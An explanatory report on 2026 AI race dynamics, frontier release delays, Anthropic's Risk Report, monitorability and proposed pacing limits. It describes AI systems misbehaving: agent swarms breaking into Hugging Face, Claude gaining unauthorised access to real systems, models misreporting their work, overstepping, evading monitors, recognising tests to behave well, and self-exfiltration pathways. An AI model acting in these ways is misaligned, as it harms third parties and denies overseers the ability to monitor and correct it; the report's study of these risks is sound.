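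The center also objects that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Amodei had already defended that change to Calvin as necessary for flexibility. The change does add flexibility, but flexibility also lets a company give way to competition. The six-week delay is some evidence that Anthropic will use that flexibility to wait as well as to proceed. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

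The remaining charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had wanted to see its ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Cimino missed the central problem.

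The ambition to lead can also change how a company judges itself. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it justify aggressively favoring its business. After the White House and AI companies reached an accord on superintelligence, Anthropic said "you can’t do safety from second place". Amodei has since agreed that this was one of several things the company could have handled better.

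OpenAI is in a similar position. According to 虎嗅网, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models at full speed for long. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, but explained in the same essay that OpenAI was still concentrating on self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Days later, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company wanted outside help.

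### Testimony from people who left

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, then moved to Anthropic and resigned in September. In posts that 虎嗅网 published in full, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because others would act irresponsibly.

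If Coxon is right, being more aware of the danger can make winning seem more urgent to a company, so it won't necessarily wait. In the race model's terms, Anthropic's staff would have high enmity, because they expect a rival's success to turn out badly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing alignment under stress, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had not solved the alignment of superintelligence. He stayed at the company, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". So8res reports that when Amodei later suggested on television that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, Coxon quickly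 rejected this.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight because his job let him see how OpenAI describes its own risks to the public.

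Still, this is testimony about motives and culture. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about two months, and neither his posts nor the reported part of Robinson's criticism identifies a model that a company released too early because of a rival. People who resign in protest are also not typical of the staff. OpenAI executives' answer to the two employees who warned them about security is better evidence of how a deadline affected a particular decision.

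### Reasons to wait

Some pressures make even a purely self-interested company more cautious. Liability is the most direct, because it makes the company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on society. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that by late November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. If the courts made developers pay for more of the damage, the loss in the formula would rise above $20 billion, and smaller reductions in risk would justify a delay.

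This has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. But Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, so if a failure would destroy the company, its owners should accept a delay that costs $800 million to cut the chance of that failure by just over 0.05 percentage points. Most failures cost the developer much less. For example, less than two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched its new flagship model to more demand than it could handle.

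Governments can make a failure more damaging for a company before any court does. The Associated Press reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, while their companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. A company that expects new rules has a reason to avoid a failure that governments could use to justify them.

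Staff have influence because they are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, according to Fortune. Siddiqui links resignations and former researchers' warnings to greater caution at OpenAI in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with staff about a voluntary pause alongside rivals. If Amodei is right about recruitment, a reputation for safety also helps a company hire the people who will build its next model.

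Customers don't always want the most capable model as soon as possible, either. A business that gives an agent access to its email, files and payment systems needs to know that the agent will follow its instructions and report honestly on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at both, so OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing it, just as it could by waiting. Competition discourages delay much less when buyers would notice the fault themselves than when the harm would fall on other people.

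## How far ahead can developers vouch for safety?

Some people claim that some AI developers cannot guarantee safety beyond the next one or two generations of models, but this claim has no known source. In autumn 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic published several similar warnings about speed, dates or levels of ability, but none specified a number of generations.

The closest answer comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned in September that alignment and monitoring were not good enough for any lab to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, 2026). Scaling means training models with ever more computing power. Pachocki didn't say how long "much longer" was. His warning also applied only to maximum speed, so a developer that slowed down could keep scaling for longer.

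In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), discussed the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Major generations have come about a year apart, so someone may have turned "a year or two" into "one or two generations", though that is only a guess. It would also have changed his meaning, because he was estimating how much extra time would help, not how long Anthropic could vouch for its models.

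In a 30 November post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They wanted to limit how far AI's abilities get ahead of people's, however many generations of models that takes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has also admitted that whether and how the alignment problems of more autonomous AI get solved is "something we are the least certain about".

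### Why Pachocki doubts that full speed can last

Pachocki separates goal alignment from value alignment. A model with goal alignment tries to do what people ask, while one with value alignment also holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or in unfamiliar situations. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, because more capable models will have to generalise to situations less and less like their training. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki thinks it is unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

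Developers mainly teach values in two ways. In one, they can have another AI compare the model's actions with written principles during reinforcement learning and reward the ones that fit. This often works very well in ordinary cases, but it depends on whether training covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but still broke into computer systems, which went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

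Developers can also rely on pretraining, by adding examples of good behavior to the data or by steering the model towards a well-behaved character it has learned from that data. But if they later reward the model for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which it adapts good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki suspects this happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

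Neither method is dependable, so developers have to check the result, and Pachocki considers these checks arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, partly to avoid later pressure to supervise that reasoning.

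OpenAI's tests show that this check is getting less reliable. Pachocki gives three causes:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning untouched.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning at all.

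The last cause would be a problem even if the model's written thoughts were all honest, because they would cover a shrinking share of what it can do. A model's behavior can therefore improve while its monitorability (how well people or other models can tell what it is doing and why) falls, leaving the developer with less evidence about a better model. GPT-6 Astra may be an example. Pachocki calls it significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, finds its lack of monitorability alarming.

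If monitoring keeps getting weaker, a developer may have to hold back a model that has shown no fault, because it cannot see enough to be confident the model is safe. This would differ from OpenAI's delays in 2026, which followed specific events or findings, such as a break-in, a hacking score or a model that misreported its own work. Engineers can fix a known fault and test the fix, but when there is no known fault, it is less clear when the developer should end the delay.

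Pachocki doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He wants to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that directly access the network's internal activity. He also thinks the world will need much smarter models to defend against other AI, which he sees as one strong argument for continuing to train them quickly. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### Anthropic's case for the models it already has

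Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gives a much more detailed argument about the company's own models, covering those up to 15 July. The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

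*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic is concerned about a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The company lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could put less than full effort into safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to use, poison the data used to train its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. Most of these are possible through internal use alone, so keeping a model from customers doesn't remove the danger.

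For each type of misalignment, Anthropic's estimate is roughly

expected harm = chance that the model has it × harm it would do unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic applies this to misalignment it already knows about and to hidden severe misalignment that shows up either across many situations or only in particular ones. The table lists the premises that keep the total low.

| Premise | Anthropic's judgement | Rests on earlier models? | What would weaken it |
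|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment does little harm | Expected harm is low | No, on the behavior of current models | The same faults in a more capable model |
| The models have no hidden severe misalignment across many situations | Such misalignment is very unlikely | Yes, in part | New training methods, or a sudden change with scale |
| Hidden severe misalignment in particular situations does little harm | Expected harm is low | Yes, in part | Situations that no test covers, or models that can carry out longer plans |
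| Safeguards catch most of what remains | Likely, but only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment across many situations | No, on current monitoring | Blind spots, or models that evade monitors |

All of this depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to judge and control them. The LessWrong post calls this the most important claim because Anthropic repeatedly treats the absence of bad signs as evidence that nothing is wrong. That inference holds only if a misaligned model would have shown signs.

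Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely:

- **Earlier models.** Less capable Anthropic models came out of similar training, and Anthropic found no such misalignment in them.
- **Deliberate experiments.** Researchers have trained models to be broadly misaligned on purpose. The bad behavior was easy to spot, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce it.
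- **The training itself.** A model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and then turn out to be severely misaligned in use.
- **Alignment tests.** The company's tests of the current models gave such misalignment many chances to show itself.

The first two are based on past models or past experiments. Anthropic considers the experiments and the training process weaker evidence than the other two. According to the LessWrong post, the company became less confident in the experiments as evidence about its own models after the Hugging Face incident, an accident at a rival.

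The four arguments are each moderately good, but most of them could fail for the same reason, so together they make a weaker case than four independent arguments would. If models had learned to hide misalignment, the clean record of earlier models, the uneventful training and the good test results could all be misleading.

### After a jump in ability

Experience with earlier models is good evidence about a slightly better model trained in much the same way, and Model 2 was only slightly better than Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence about a new generation. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A clean record also means less if the earlier models could not have carried out a harmful plan. Part of Anthropic's case is that current models can't complete all the steps needed to cause a catastrophe, which will no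 longer hold once a model can.

The premise about known misalignment weakens as models become more capable, even if they behave no worse than before. Amodei made this point about the Hugging Face swarm, saying that the same misalignment could have been catastrophic in more capable models. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do three times as much damage each time. Its expected harm is 50% higher, even though its alignment score has improved.

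Anthropic similarly called its Mythos Preview both its "best-aligned model" and the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. In a separate risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen the model show a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but it did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

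A developer may not notice a jump in capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Near-perfect scores on these tests hide further gains, as they do on Epoch's index.

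Covert capabilities are also showing early signs of change. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its visible reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious acts and no long-term strategic deception. This is evidence in the model's favour, but weaker evidence than the same result would be for a model without those skills.

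### When a model recognises a test

The same problem affects alignment tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic believes its tests hold up against this, according to the LessWrong post, but it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a safety test could be weakened if models can recognise it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and a good test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model in a hundred. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 91% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 5% to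 4.6%, and the developer cannot tell from the pass alone which case applies.

An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that "we may already be at the highest capability level" at which anyone can trust alignment scores. He expects models to read the safety protocols and the code they run in, recognise traps, and behave well in them. Scores would then rise as they do on any other benchmark, regardless of what the models would do if nobody could stop them. If he is right, developers can't vouch even for the next generation, however well it scores.

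His argument is hard to test because he counts good behavior as almost no evidence of safety. But it does rest on observed bad behavior, such as that of the agent swarms of 2026, in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He writes that even someone who knew about every mistake in the set-up would not have predicted this. The swarms also suggest a limit to his claim, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved during a test. Current models evidently don't always behave well when tested, so tests can still find serious faults.

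A model can also do harm when it mistakes real systems for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the set-up and the systems were real. A developer that trains its models to be less cautious in simulations takes on this risk, but it may learn less about what they can do if it trains them to treat every simulation as real.

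### Would anyone catch the harm?

Anthropic's final safeguard is that it would probably notice harmful behavior in time. For reversible harm that arises inside the company, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make more than one attempt, that many of these attempts would be monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one, after which staff would stop the rest.

Repeated attempts make detection much more likely, but only if the monitors' failures are independent. In that case, monitors with a 20% chance of catching each attempt have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, but they will catch none if all ten fall in the same blind spot.

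Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind while looking for its own security incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

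The wider scan is reassuring, though it relied on Claude to check Claude. The incidents also came from tests, and Anthropic may monitor its everyday internal use more closely. Still, the company took about seven months to find the January incident. That would be far too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop a model before it did this.

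### What outside reviewers made of it

METR has reviewed two parts of the *Risk Report*, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they could assess the report's reasoning but had little means of checking the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. It sent comments before publication, and METR made minor changes in response but kept all its conclusions.

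METR saw far more, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether existing models have crossed a threshold, neither can say with much confidence when a future model will cross it.

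The LessWrong post is more critical of the method. Its author finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and thinks Anthropic's case that eight pathways are enough rests on having tried hard to think of others. The post also notes that Anthropic published the *Risk Report* before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. But the author accepts the combined case that hidden misalignment across many situations is unlikely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately encouraged, mainly because the company disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

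Anthropic's report goes out of date quickly. By November the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two point releases beyond Mythos 5. Periodic reports let a developer update its argument as models change, but each one covers only models that already exist.

### Can today's models align tomorrow's?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that current models are fairly well aligned, but that serious trouble could still come later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers where a dangerous model could come from. He has become less worried about pretraining, and has cut his estimate for that threat from 5–10% to 1–5%. He is more concerned about training on long tasks.

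Some things are useful for almost any long task. A model that has to run a business for a year, for instance, will do better if it has more money, computing power and access, and if nobody switches it off. If training rewards success at enough tasks like that, the model may learn to seek resources and power in general. A model trained to answer questions or fix single bugs has much less opportunity to learn this. Good behavior by today's models is therefore limited evidence about models trained on much longer tasks, which is where the industry is heading. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fits this worry, since it was more persistent and more inclined to overstep, though a single model is weak evidence.

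The hopeful reply is that each generation of models can help align the next. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, but that alignment has kept improving. It argues that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another. Pachocki adds that alignment has usually advanced along with AI in general. For example, developers could only start reading models' reasoning once models reasoned in writing. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, and Mowshowitz thinks Pachocki is ultimately counting on this.

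Amodei makes a related case for slowing down now. He writes that studying the alignment of dangerous AI in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A developer that accepts this has a reason to study each generation for longer before training the next.

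But the plan needs helpers that developers can trust. In the *Personal Statement*, an OpenAI researcher fears that models may soon slant their advice on alignment, perhaps because of how they expect people to react or how they would prefer developers to train later models. He also thinks human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

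Mowshowitz objects instead that an automated alignment researcher looks much like any other automated researcher, so a company that builds one also speeds up the work on making models more capable. Alignment would have to gain more from the tool than capability does, and Pachocki himself concedes that alignment may not sufficiently outpace general progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* also warns that AI "will not be a magic bullet", and that developers cannot wait for AI to solve alignment while they use models for increasingly important work.

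How much models can help probably depends on how easily people can check their work. When OpenAI's agents found holes in its containment in September, engineers could confirm each hole and close it. If a model recommends a training method because it will give the next model better values, people can't check that claim as directly. AI help will therefore probably shorten security delays sooner than alignment delays. The *Risk Report* includes a small example of the harder case, a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude.

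### Guaranteeing safety, expecting harm, refusing to release

None of the statements "we can't guarantee that this is safe", "we think this will do harm" and "we won't release it" implies another, but people can easily hear the first as one of the other two.

No developer can strictly guarantee that even its current models are safe. Amodei wrote in November that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. The nearest thing to a guarantee would be an argument that shows the risk is very low and that outsiders could audit, as described in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. The paper suggests, as a possible standard, a total chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. Split equally among 20 models, that would allow each a chance of about one in 8,000. Anthropic describes its risk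 as "low" without giving a comparable number.

A developer can fail that standard and still think harm is unlikely. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. That is at least 40 times the suggested limit, although the estimate covers all AI and the limit covers one company. But someone who puts a risk at 10% still thinks the disaster probably won't happen. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, which is much closer to expecting it.

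Anthropic's term "expected harm" adds to the confusion because it means a probability-weighted average, which can be large even when harm is unlikely.

A developer that fears serious harm may still release models, for instance because it thinks its rivals' models would be worse or that the world needs better AI for defense. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman warned of AI beyond human control and, in the same post, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A developer may also withhold a model it considers fairly safe. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 even though it rated the risk as low, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty and overstepping without predicting a catastrophe.

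A model could do harm even if its developer firmly refuses to release it, because the developer's own staff may use it every day. In its misalignment argument, Anthropic treats internal use as more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe. A developer that announced it could vouch for only two more generations could still train the third, use it internally, and decide later whether to release it.

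## Could law or agreements between developers make delays longer?

A developer that waits alone may lose its lead. A rule that stopped all the leading developers at the same point would remove much of that risk and make it easier for each to wait longer. By early December 2026, they had not agreed on such a rule. The European Union could restrict sales of a dangerous model, California relied mainly on disclosure, and the US Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

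### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But they also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power,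 so they want to limit it without ending it.

The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026). He asked developers to commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he suggested is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

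Such a limit could cause much longer delays than those of 2026. OpenAI's pauses ended when engineers fixed particular weaknesses, but this limit would end only with a research advance that nobody can schedule. It would also apply to training, so developers couldn't keep using stronger models internally while customers waited.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki suggests perplexity as a yardstick, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was as unsure on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a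 perplexity of 1, the best possible score.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them. The middle columns below convert the losses, assuming natural logarithms.

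| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki favours this measure because he thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. If surprising new abilities appear mainly when prediction improves, one number could be used to track progress at every company, however much of the research AI does. A limit on computing power would be less reliable, because developers keep learning to train better models with the same number of chips. A METR employee who posts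 as Tenobrus makes this point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Nobody can tell from the score what a model will be able to do, though. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, but he expects models to get better at recognising tests and harder to audit, so he wants safeguards in place before then.

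OpenAI's models could reach a loss of 0.70 soon. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but hardly improved on its loss, so nearly all of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 happened within about a year. At that pace, OpenAI would need roughly five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70. A limit at 0.70 could therefore stop its next major generation, if developers agreed on one in time. The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurements, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

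### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he found three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these drawbacks with his figures.

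The most serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let through o3, the stronger model.

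Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat at almost no cost by adjusting how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker.

His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses several thousand RL environments (practice tasks in which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

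Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If the first company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop even though its model was no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this if both companies used the same text and neither had trained on it.

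These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Both companies would therefore accept several measures, and disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan's additions measure the dangers more directly but are easier to dispute. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research.

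### Amodei's plan for legislation

In his first essay on pacing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: companies would give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the speed of development, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks that it is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

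His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines five principles for a US law. They would affect delays in different ways:

- Risk assessments would make developers examine the dangers of models they sell. They would cause a delay only if a developer or regulator acted on the results.
- Testing and auditing would give outsiders a chance to find a fault before customers did.
- Embedded evaluators could see problems during development, when a company might otherwise keep them to itself.
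- Speed limits on self-improvement would require a wait even if nobody had found a fault. Their purpose is to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control.
- Pacing the frontier would slow the development of the most capable models more generally.

Amodei calls this an early outline, and a legislature would still have to choose numbers and an enforcer. He had been more specific about the government's role in June, when he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government that could block a model for failing these tests could also decide how long the delay lasted.

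Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of the plan. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted both the 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research and the six-week pretraining delay. These steps can affect its next release without legislation, but they bind only Anthropic, which can drop them. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, but so far his ideas have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

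### Letters and voluntary accords

Pressure for coordination has also come from developers' own staff, 1,134 of whom signed the open letter in July on slowing frontier development. Their central request, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for governments to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, without proposing a limit that would trigger a delay. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation, since an international agreement may take longer.

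A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on every frontier developer to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with terms that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. Its signatories did not want the framework to replace legislation, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for it.

President Trump and six companies signed a less demanding agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that developers should have four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

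1. Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use
2. An internal team that checks those controls
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

An audit could lead a board to hold back a model, but the accord sets no threshold at which the board must do so and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's most useful provision for lengthening delays may be the promise to meet regularly and set common standards, because those meetings could produce a shared limit. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity would help fulfil that promise.

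The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, so the call doesn't oblige anyone to wait. Shared warnings could still cause a delay if one developer's incident led another to check its own models.

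### Which laws can stop a release?

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Can restrict a model in the EU or take it off the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Mainly requires disclosure, with fines for breaking a published safety framework |
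| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mainly requires safety frameworks and disclosure |
| Older US federal powers | In use, but on uncertain legal ground | The government has ordered one developer to cut off a model |
| FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill | Before Congress since 23 July 2026 | None unless it becomes law |

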